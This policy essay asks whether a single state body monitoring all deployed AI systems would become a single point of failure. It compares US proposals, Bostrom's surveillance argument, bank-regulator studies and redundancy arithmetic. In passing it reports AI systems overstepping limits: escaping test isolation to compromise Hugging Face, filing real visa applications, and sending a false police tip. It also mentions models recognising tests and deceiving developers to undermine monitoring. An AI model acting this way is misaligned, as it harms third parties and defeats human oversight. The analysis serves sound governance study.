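# Single points of failure when one state body monitors every deployed AI system

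## What would one body watching every AI system see and control?

A central monitor is a single state body that receives information on every AI system in use in its territory, or worldwide. No government has announced one, but several United States proposals in 2026 included parts of the idea, after a run of incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had asked them to do. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) recounts that in July, OpenAI's models got past the isolation controls in the company's own cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The public learned of this from the two companies, but a state body that could observe such tests itself might not have had to wait for them to disclose it.

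A body that monitors every deployed AI system could become a single point of failure, meaning a part whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. Whether it does depends on what other protections are in place. If developers keep up their own safeguards, and courts and outside researchers continue their work, the public still has some protection when the monitor misses something. But the monitor can also cause harm that would not have happened without it, by leaking the information it holds or by switching off a system people rely on.

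A model is the trained program, and a system is the model plus the software around it. People call a system an agent when its software lets the model browse the web, send email or run code by itself. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time.

### Seeing, judging and stopping

People who argue about a central monitor often imagine bodies with different powers. The power to see means receiving information. The power to judge means deciding what the information shows, such as whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The power to stop means ordering a system restricted or shut down.

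A 2026 episode shows that seeing what an AI system did, judging it and deciding how to respond are separate jobs. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form on a State Department website. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic could see what had happened and told the government. Someone then had to judge whether this was clumsy software or a system ignoring its limits, and someone had to decide whether to continue the testing. A central monitor could take over any one of these jobs without taking over the others.

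The dangers depend on what the body has the power to do. A body that can only monitor AI systems can leak information, but it cannot shut down a hospital's software by mistake. A body that can also judge systems, but not stop them, can publish a wrong verdict, which others are free to ignore. If the body can stop systems, its mistakes take effect immediately.

### What could it receive?

The possibilities run from a list of company names to the words people type. From least to most intrusive:

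1. A register of systems: who runs what, and whom to call. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, has something close. A large developer could not build or operate a frontier model without first filing its names, addresses, contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. Strictly this is a register of companies. It would not list every running copy of every model.

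2. Incident reports. In October 2026 the National Security Agency, the federal standards institute (NIST) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) issued voluntary guidance on handling incidents that arise while developers train and test advanced agents. In that guidance, as Hoefer explains, a control incident is an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if the effects never leave the company. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but made one foreseeable or imminent. The catch is that a monitor living on reports learns only what developers notice. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October.

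3. Test results. US developers already work with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on tests before release, according to OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*. They do so on their own terms. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three policy specialists, one of them formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, point out that companies grant this access at their discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. Results also go stale, because developers keep changing a system after the test.

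4. Computing records: which data centre ran how many chips, for whom and for how long. The FRONTIER Act counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and records like these would let a monitor check that number without taking the developer's word. Suppose 100,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together they manage 4 × 10¹⁹, and they reach 10²⁶ in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A month of that is hard to hide from anyone holding the chip logs and the electricity bill. The records would show that somebody trained something large, but not what it can do.

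5. Usage summaries. These are counts without names: how many people used a model, for what sort of task, how often it refused a question about pathogens. A sudden jump in refusals would show up. The person behind it would not.

6. Live conversations. This means the prompts and answers themselves as they happen, along with whatever an agent clicks, buys or runs. Only with these could a monitor catch one person misusing a system, or one system misbehaving, while it is still going on. It would also end up holding the medical worries, legal questions and unpublished research of everyone who uses AI.

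Registers, incident reports, test results and computing records mostly contain information about companies. Usage summaries include some information about the public, and live conversations contain information about particular people. The move from companies to people is the biggest change across these sources, and a proposal's supporters may well be picturing a monitor that sees company records while its critics picture one that reads private conversations.

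### How could it fail?

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve those it regulates instead of the public. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. For example, testers who hope to work at an AI lab next year might give its new model the benefit of the doubt on a worrying biology result.

Compromise means that an outsider or a disloyal insider gains access to the monitor's data, tools or commands. A spy could copy the test reports on an unreleased model and learn which tricks defeat its safeguards before the developer fixes them. Specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations expect a body with early access to every lab's models to become "one of the world's highest-value espionage targets". Incident reports would attract thieves too, because a candid one describes exactly which safeguards failed.

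Abuse means that the monitor, or the government above it, uses its powers for purposes other than safety. For example, a minister might ask for the chatbot conversations of a reporter who has been writing about him. Often the abuse develops gradually, which is usually called function creep. An agency might collect usage data to find people building weapons, share it with the tax office, and then share it with anyone else who asks.

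An error or outage could cause serious problems without anyone intending harm. A faulty test could mark a harmless coding model as dangerous, and thousands of firms would lose it overnight. Or the reporting portal could go down on the same weekend that an agent escapes its test environment.

Distinguishing these failures matters because a fix for one may do nothing for another. Strong security doesn't prevent a monitor from being captured, and a monitor that judges every model correctly can still be hacked and expose everything it holds.

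### How far do existing plans go?

Most current plans cover only frontier models or tests before release. They don't propose a central body to monitor every AI system live while it is in use.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves, overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as frontier-class. At first, labs would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look at cyber and biological capabilities, signs of deception and attempts to get around guardrails. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model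 would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market.

Under Hassabis's proposal, the body would see a few models for about a month, have a strong power to judge them, and later gain the power to keep them off the market. It would see rather little after release, though labs would work with it on critical vulnerabilities. Hassabis briefly adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if things became serious enough, which is a far larger power than blocking a model that fails a test. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Anthropic head Dario Amodei and OpenAI head Sam Altman all favour outside testing and a body that can limit access to systems it considers too dangerous.

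The White House was considering its own version in the same month. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan was partly a response to complaints about improvised interventions, such as the export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 model in June. In July President Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, which was one of several under consideration. Officials had not settled which tests the regulator would run, what the SEC would do or who would pay, and industry funding is itself disputed. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed an independent federal agency for AI, which would keep the work inside government, whereas FINRA is technically outside it.

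The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is much more specific. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. Duties grow with the size of the developer, and each tier keeps the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
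| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending across three years | Register; publish a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; send in regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending across three years | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

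The term "critical safety incident" covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), loss of control over the model, catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer to undermine monitoring. The 72 hours start when the developer has reason to believe one of these has occurred.

On paper the bill splits the three powers. Reports go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who also licenses the private organisations, called verifiers, that do most of the judging. Verifiers decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. They therefore have to put a value on what the model is good for, as well as assess its risk.

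The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final order after 90, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

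The split between monitoring AI systems and stopping them is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and must consult that officer before issuing an order, but does not need the officer's agreement, so both powers belong to one department under one person. The section on emergency orders would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. The power to stop a model therefore looks much like a single point of failure, because nobody else in the federal government could act on that ground if the Secretary were wrong, slow or friendly with the developer.

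The bill may also give access to more information than its main duties suggest. Verifiers would get whatever unredacted records and systems they reasonably need, and the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could request the material behind a verifier's report. These clauses neither mention users' conversations nor exclude logs of them.

None of this is law. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

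The administration's task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, is already at work. On 4 October, he put Jay Clayton, his Director of National Intelligence, at its head, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

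The Super Intelligence Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the members commissioned a study of AI risks and discussed no new rules. Michael is to build a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). EconoTimes reported that on 12 November the members discussed national standards for reporting incidents but adopted none. A 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share certain cyber threat information is due to expire on 11 December, which may make some companies less willing to share it.

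So the task force has a growing power to see, some power to judge, and no announced power of its own to stop anything. That understates it a little. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, describes the group as focusing on current law, and its members run agencies that have plenty of current law to use. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies. (The Justice Department has a separate Super Intelligence Task Force, the subject of Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. Its job is to keep bad actors from manipulating the technology.)

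The EU and China already oversee AI under binding rules. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Developers must notify the Commission of the most powerful ones, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information, run its own evaluations and order a model restricted or withdrawn. In China, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of swaying opinion must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration. This rule does not cover systems that a firm uses only internally.

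### What would stay out of sight?

Use inside companies is the hardest gap to excuse, since the government already knows the firms that own the systems. Hassabis's review begins at most 30 days before release, and by then a lab may have been using the model in its own research for months. The intrusion at Hugging Face came out of an internal test, so there was no release to review. The FRONTIER Act does better here, because large developers would have to summarise the risks of internal use, normally every three months. Verifiers would examine internal use at the very large developers, but at the other large ones the company writes the summary itself. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that firms also disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

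Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private machine, where neither the developer nor a monitor receives a record of what it does. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. They also note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments. A power to stop models would have limited reach here. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but it would be hard to apply to an unconnected person running a copy on a laptop.

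The bill deliberately excludes smaller models. Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, praised it in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office for covering only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. The Under Secretary could raise the 10²⁶ computing threshold but has no matching authority to lower it, even as better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing. A model as capable as today's frontier models could then fall below the threshold without being any safer. Hassabis's benchmarks avoid this problem by measuring ability directly, unless the body keeps raising the pass mark to follow the frontier. In that case, last year's dangerous models would also no longer be covered.

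The bill excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the monitor would examine companies closely but barely examine its own government's AI.

Better reporting rules could narrow some of these gaps, but to see private copies, a monitor would have to watch people's own computers. That comes close to the near-universal surveillance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued humanity might need to survive certain inventions.

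## What can one monitor do that several cannot?

The broadest argument for watching everyone mostly concerns technologies other than AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn beneficial white balls and grey ones that do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one by luck, and nobody can uninvent a technology.

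His main example is an atomic bomb that is easier to make. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass had worked just as well, no government could have confiscated all the glass, and the secret would have leaked or somebody would have rediscovered it. With so many angry people able to build a bomb, many cities would have been destroyed.

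### How Bostrom arrives at surveillance

The hypothesis itself is that if technology keeps developing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade. The condition has three features:

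- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing something highly illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these people the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom then finds most of the possible remedies too weak. Stopping all research is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Secrecy only delays the danger, and threats of punishment don't work on people with nothing they want to keep. Changing people's motives helps surprisingly little. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which in a world of eight billion is more than 8,000 people. Halving that number would still leave thousands, and he estimates that it would cut the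 risk from an easily used weapon by only 5 or 10 percent.

That leaves policing good enough to catch anyone who starts preparing an attack, plus global governance strong enough to make every state do that policing. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software would interpret the feed and pass anything suspicious to a human officer. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world GDP. The system would take many years to build, but the warning before a disaster might be only hours or days, so a society might have to build it early and leave it mostly switched off.

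An AI model that could coach an untrained person through making a pandemic pathogen would come close to Bostrom's easy bomb. But the most capable models currently run on the computers of a few companies, so monitoring can be much narrower than tags around necks. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored providers could make DNA to order, so that nobody needs their own DNA synthesis machine. Monitoring the companies that run frontier models is the same idea, and it works until people can download a model that is just as dangerous.

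The argument also calls for complete coverage, which a system could provide without one organisation having sole control. To make abuse harder, Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before the system operates and each official sees only the information the task requires.

Bostrom acknowledges that he says little about the dangers. He concedes that strong surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. A world government would be a "single point of failure", because if a bad ideology took it over, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. (A later section discusses the fear of lasting tyranny.) Even a surveillance system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for someone to activate. He replies that a careful project begun in calm times might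 prevent a worse one begun in a panic. But he doesn't decide whether the hypothesis is true or whether surveillance would be worth it overall.

### Noticing one pattern across several companies

A more modest case for a central monitor is that it could notice things no company can see by itself. Suppose a jailbreak works on one lab's model on Monday and on a rival's on Wednesday. Each lab would see only the attack on its own model and fix only that model. Anyone who received both reports would suspect that the jailbreak works on models in general, and could warn the other labs on Wednesday evening.

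Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes an early-warning system built around this advantage. He borrows from the banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis, when regulators learned that checking banks one at a time can miss a risk building up in all of them. The system would cover AI that labs use internally, which is exactly where Hassabis's plan sees least. It would start as a voluntary pilot and work like this:

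1. Someone finds a problem and reports it. The finder might be a lab's own tester, a hired attacker, an outside researcher or a government evaluator. The report could concern a dangerous capability, signs that a system is escaping control, a security breach or a hidden flaw in a model's behaviour.
2. A government coordinator ranks the report. It considers how much damage the system could do, whether a breach is confirmed or only possible, and whether other labs are reporting something similar.
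3. The coordinator sends the report to one of four specialist groups, which cover cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, loss of control, and theft or sabotage.
4. That group follows a plan it agreed in advance. It might have a network isolated or someone's access revoked, and it would take an extreme case to the National Security Council.

The second step uses the signal from two laboratories. It fires when the same class of jailbreak succeeds against systems at two or more labs within one reporting window, or when several labs cross a previously declared dangerous-capability threshold in the same period. The coordinator would also look for shared causes, such as overlapping training data or a cloud provider or software tool that both labs use.

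Two is a low threshold, and if many jailbreaks work on several models, the signal may fire so often that the specialists stop paying attention. Mehta wants to test the system with simulated attacks. He admits that nobody has yet shown that the coordinator could see the whole sector, and that the claim so far rests on where it would sit. Banking regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure how banks depend on one another.

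His proposal also has a second layer, which sets how strict a lab's controls should be. One of its scores estimates how far the damage from a misbehaving model could spread:

exposure = training compute × autonomy × reach

Mehta's score multiplies the operations used to train a model by its ratings for autonomy and reach, each from 0 to 1. Scoring requires a view of every lab, because a 1 for autonomy means "as autonomous as the most autonomous system anywhere in the sector". In Mehta's example, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations rates 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which gives a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the lab has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so the coordinator uses the top of each plausible range, 0.85 and 0.25. This doubles the score to about 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the illustrative cut-off of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier. A lab that withholds information therefore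 gets tighter controls.

### What if the coordinator becomes the threat?

Mehta acknowledges that a coordinator with so much power over the labs could spy on their capabilities under cover of safety reporting, make them cooperate with intelligence services, require secret backdoors or punish a lab that had fallen out of political favour. Starting with a voluntary scheme doesn't remove the danger, since a hostile government could inherit the reporting pipeline and make it compulsory. He calls this a "first-class limitation of any centralised-coordinator design, including this one".

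He proposes several safeguards. The law would limit what officials may use the reports for and penalize any other use. Reports would contain evidence about capabilities and security but no model weights, user data or sensitive commercial details. A board with seats for labs and civil society would oversee the coordinator and publish reports on its access to data. Labs could challenge important decisions in court. The arrangement would expire unless the legislature renewed it.

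Some of these would hold up better than others against a hostile government. A government with a loyal legislature could renew the powers, loosen the limits on use and fill the board with friends. It would find it harder to misuse conversations that the coordinator never collected, although it could order the coordinator to start collecting them. Without user data, however, Mehta's coordinator would not catch a lone user who was getting help with a pathogen, so the safest version of his system does little about the person Bostrom worries about most.

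### Would separate agencies share what they know?

Several agencies could spot the same patterns as a single monitor if they shared everything promptly. Without sharing, they could miss some. Suppose six labs report to three agencies, two labs to each, and a problem strikes two labs at random. The chance that both labs report to the same agency is one in five. Otherwise, no agency sees both reports unless another agency passes one on.

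The best-known evidence that agencies don't do this is in *How to do it?* (2004), the closing chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report. It found that before the attacks, nobody was firmly in charge and able to draw intelligence from anywhere in the government, assign responsibilities and check that agencies had carried them out. Agencies sometimes cooperated, but an agency that asks another for help has usually already decided what the problem is, whereas agencies working jointly define it together from the start.

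Incentives made this worse. The 9/11 Commission pointed out that nobody was punished for failing to share information, and that agencies kept to a culture of "need to know". According to the Federation of American Scientists, the commission's staff rejected Attorney General John Ashcroft's explanation of the failure as an oversimplification. He had attributed it to 1995 Justice Department memoranda that had helped to separate intelligence officers from criminal investigators.

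The 9/11 Commission recommended a single intelligence director and a National Counterterrorism Center, and the Center for Public Integrity records that Congress created both in 2004. But the commission wanted the data to stay decentralized. Washington Technology's *Commission calls for decentralized intelligence network* (2004) reported that agencies would keep their own databases and make them searchable by others, rather than send everything through a central hub. The commission also wanted report writers to separate the content of each report from the sources and methods behind it, so that the content could be shared more widely.

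The 9/11 case supports giving someone the job of connecting reports and assigning the response, but not putting all the data in one place. A similar system for AI might remove trade secrets from a lab's incident reports and let several agencies search the rest. The case for compulsory reporting is stronger for AI, because the intelligence agencies belonged to the same government, while AI labs are competitors with good commercial reasons to keep quiet about their failures.

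### Leaving no gap between jurisdictions

If several monitors share the work, a company may be able to choose the most lenient one. In American banking, regulators can differ widely in strictness even when they apply the same rules.

Banks chartered by a US state answer to both state and federal regulators. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns inspecting many of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. They rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble), based on factors such as its capital, its loans and the quality of its management. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2014) used this rotation as a natural experiment to compare how the two regulators treated the same bank. The comparison would be misleading if weak banks could pick a lenient regulator, but the schedule determined which one came next.

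| Rating changes, 1996 to 2010 | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners, who partly reversed their downgrades at the next visit. On average, a bank's rating worsened by about 0.07 points after a first federal examination and recovered about 0.05 points at the state examination that followed. These averages are small because most visits left the rating unchanged. The gap was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion.

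Later outcomes suggest that the state examiners were too soft rather than the federal ones too harsh. If the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger, the bank was 40 percent more likely to end up in severe distress. States with wider gaps also had more bank failures, and Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that federal toughness reduced lending. They do not claim to have proven that the gap caused the failures.

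The economists identified some of the reasons. State examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high, presumably to protect jobs and lending, so supervision was loosest when banks were weakest. Poor training was another reason. The economists found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks that might later hire them.

Banks seem to have noticed the difference. States with more lenient examiners attracted more new banks, including some that relocated from other states. At the federal level, the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 by changing its legal form, after its previous regulators had become more critical of its lending.

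American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reported that state regulators called the study biased because two of its four economists worked at Federal Reserve banks. The ratings are confidential, so the project needed insiders, and outsiders can't easily check the results. The rotation makes it hard to attribute the gap in ratings to differences between banks, but it is weaker evidence about which regulator was right.

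Before the rotation began, state and federal regulators oversaw the banks in the study at the same time. When they started taking turns, ratings became more lenient compared with those of similar banks outside the scheme. Supervision therefore weakened because the tough examiner was absent from every second visit, and two examiners working together had been stricter. This complicates the study's frequent use as a case for a single regulator, since replacing both regulators with one would have helped only if the tough one remained.

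For AI, the closest domestic parallel is the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, since a very large developer would have a strong incentive to prefer a lenient one. A central monitor that did the judging itself would solve that problem within the country, but not if a company moved its work abroad. Mehta would handle this as bank regulators do, with international standards that each country's own supervisor applies, and he thinks agreement between the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would help a great deal. But supervisors can apply the same standard differently, as the American examiners did when they gave different ratings on a common scale.

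### Pooling scarce experts

Few people can test a frontier model properly, and AI companies pay those people very well. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) point out that a fragmented system makes every organisation compete for the same machine-learning specialists. Smaller countries and charities also struggle to send people to every organisation's meetings.

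The bank study suggests that the quality of examiners matters more than their number. States that spent more of their budget on training, or whose examiners had more experience, gave ratings closer to the federal ones. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference. Five thinly staffed AI monitors might therefore detect less than one good one, even if they employed more people in total.

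Experts also need access. Mehta gives an hour of testing more weight when the tester is independent of the lab and can see inside the model. His example model has had 1,680 hours of testing, mostly by the lab's own staff, and after weighting these count as only 588 hours toward an illustrative minimum of 1,000. A fully independent team with complete access could make up the 412-hour shortfall in 412 hours. With the limited online access he assumes for a national AI safety institute, the same team would need 1,030 hours.

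A lab would probably find it easier to give full access to its models to one public body than to five, because each additional body is another place from which a spy could steal them. But if a single monitor's team never thinks of a way to attack a model, nobody else has the access to try it.

### Acting fast

When several agencies could act, each may wait for another to go first. Washington Mutual, which had $300 billion in assets, collapsed in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. A congressional investigation blamed delays caused by conflict between two regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. In SIEPR's *Fixing the Fracture* (2025), Amit Seru, one of the four economists behind the bank study, sees the same problem in the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic in 2023. Regulators acted too late and then shifted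 the blame, although Silicon Valley Bank's losses on bonds had been an early warning.

The divided regulators in these cases were slow, but that doesn't show that a single regulator would have been faster, since it could also miss a warning or be afraid to act on one. Seru himself wants fewer overlaps and a scorecard for regulators, and he doubts that abolishing the split between state and federal supervision is practical.

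A central monitor would be faster mainly because nobody would have to ask whose job it is to respond. If an agent started copying itself to new computers on a Saturday night, it could keep spreading until two departments agreed on Monday who should act. Mehta's specialist groups have some of the same advantage because they know beforehand which emergencies they are responsible for.

Setting up the central body can take years, particularly across borders. Cihon and colleagues note that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months. If a worldwide AI monitor took that long to negotiate, several generations of models would be released and replaced before its rules were settled.

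### When is a central body worse than fragmentation?

Cihon and colleagues studied trade, climate and other international regimes to identify the benefits and drawbacks of centralising. Their example of the benefits is the World Trade Organization, whose rules carry so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Environmental policy shows the drawbacks of dividing responsibility. A treaty to protect the ozone layer encouraged the use of chemicals called HFCs, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases and so a problem for climate policy. A single body responsible for both ozone and climate might have noticed this sooner.

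The first problem with a worldwide monitor is membership, because it is hard to get nearly every country to join a treaty with strict rules. The negotiators of the Paris climate agreement weakened its legal obligations so that the United States could join. The countries with the most advanced AI would have the most to give up under a worldwide monitor, so the monitor might have to choose between having real powers and including the countries it most needs to watch.

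A central body also gives lobbyists a single place to go. Cihon and colleagues don't think this is decisive, because the richest companies can afford to lobby everywhere, while smaller groups cannot.

Being able to choose between institutions can also be useful. Campaigners stuck in slow talks about landmines took the issue elsewhere and got a treaty banning them. Banks used the choice to find a softer regulator, but a researcher could use it to get an alarming finding heard after one monitor had dismissed it. With only one monitor, the researcher would have no other official to call.

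Cihon and colleagues think the worst outcome is a central body that does its job badly but survives, which they call "a fate worse than fragmentation". Institutions are hard to change once they exist, and a weak one can block the creation of something better. For example, an AI monitor might keep approving models with tests that the newest systems had learned to recognise. Companies would point to the approvals, politicians would consider the problem solved, and anyone who proposed a second body would be told that the country already had one. If the monitor failed in public instead, the embarrassment could make even a much better proposal harder to pass.

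Cihon and colleagues draw their evidence from treaties, which are unusually hard to amend. A national legislature could fix its own AI monitor more quickly if it wanted to. They suggest planning for changes from the start, with regular renegotiation, powers that expire, and a structure that can take on new tasks piece by piece. Before centralising, they would watch whether the existing bodies contradict each other, whether they cooperate, and whether they fill the gaps by themselves.

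They also point out that separate institutions collapse completely only if all of them break at the same time. That is less reassuring if whatever breaks one of them would also break the others.

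## How much does a second monitor reduce the risk?

Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor misses a dangerous AI system with probability p = 0.10. A country with three such monitors working independently would overlook a dangerous system only if all three missed it. The chance of that is 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or one in a thousand, at three times the cost of a single monitor.

Engineers have learned to distrust such a large reduction in risk, because multiplying the monitors' miss rates works only if the monitors are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the others no more likely. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996. Its guidance computer produced a number too big to handle, shut down and passed control to a backup. The backup was identical, so it hit the same problem and shut down a few milliseconds later.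 The rocket veered off course 39 seconds into its flight and broke up, destroying the four satellites on board.

### When monitors fail together

In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several supposedly independent monitors fail together. For example, three AI monitors might all use the same tests or rely on the same incomplete company report. Rausand's risk assessment lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures*, distinguish the root cause (why one part failed) from the coupling factor (why others failed with it). Looking for coupling factors means looking for what the parts share, such as staff, procedures, software or location.

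The simplest way to include this in the arithmetic takes one extra number. Let β be the share of each monitor's misses that come from a cause affecting all of them. The chance that all n monitors miss a danger is then roughly:

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Extra monitors reduce the misses that each monitor makes for its own reasons, but not the misses they share. Suppose each monitor misses a problem with probability 0.1, and a fifth of those misses share a cause. The shared part is then 0.02 and each monitor's own part is 0.08. Three monitors would all miss with probability 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 0.0205. That is about five times better than one monitor, whereas three monitors with fully independent misses would be a hundred times better.

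| Number of monitors | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, if a fifth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0264 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0205 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0200 |

In the last column, the second monitor provides nearly all the benefit. Adding more monitors can't push the figure below βp, which is 0.02 here, so the improvement over a single monitor can never exceed a factor of 1/β. Jones (2025) reaches the same conclusion about hardware in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference paper. Common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, and Jones finds that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little.

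A fifth is pessimistic by hardware standards. Rausand cites an industrial safety standard, IEC 61508, whose checklist of about 40 questions gives a β between 1 and 10 percent for sensors. But that range may be too low for AI testers, because they go to the same conferences, read the same papers and hire each other's staff.

Rausand also points out that the formula is crude. It assumes that a shared cause affects either every monitor or none, so it can't describe two out of five failing together. It also holds p fixed when β changes, although removing a shared cause should reduce total misses. Suppose the three monitors drop a flawed test they all relied on, which halves the shared misses to 0.01 and leaves their own misses at 0.08. The chance that all three miss falls from 0.0205 to about 0.0105. Adding a fourth monitor instead would reduce it only to 0.0200.

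Monitors with a shared weakness may also fail at different times. In Rausand's example, damp air in a room slowly ruins several gas detectors, and the failures can be far apart in time. AI tests could gradually become less effective in a similar way, as developers train new models on material that resembles the tests. The first monitor to notice that its tests had stopped working could warn the others, provided they were in contact.

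### Stopping a system needs a different rule

Adding monitors also raises the risk of stopping a harmless system if any one of them can act alone. If each of three bodies independently has a 0.05 chance of wrongly ordering a stop, the chance of at least one wrongful order is 1 − 0.95³, or 0.143. Requiring two to agree lowers the chance of a wrongful stop to 0.007. But a dangerous system then stays in use whenever at least two of the three miss it, which has a probability of 0.028 if each independently has a 0.1 chance of missing it.

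| Who can stop a system | Wrongful stop | Failure to stop a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| A single monitor | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Any one of three | 0.143 | 0.001 |
| Any two of three | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| All three together | 0.0001 | 0.271 |

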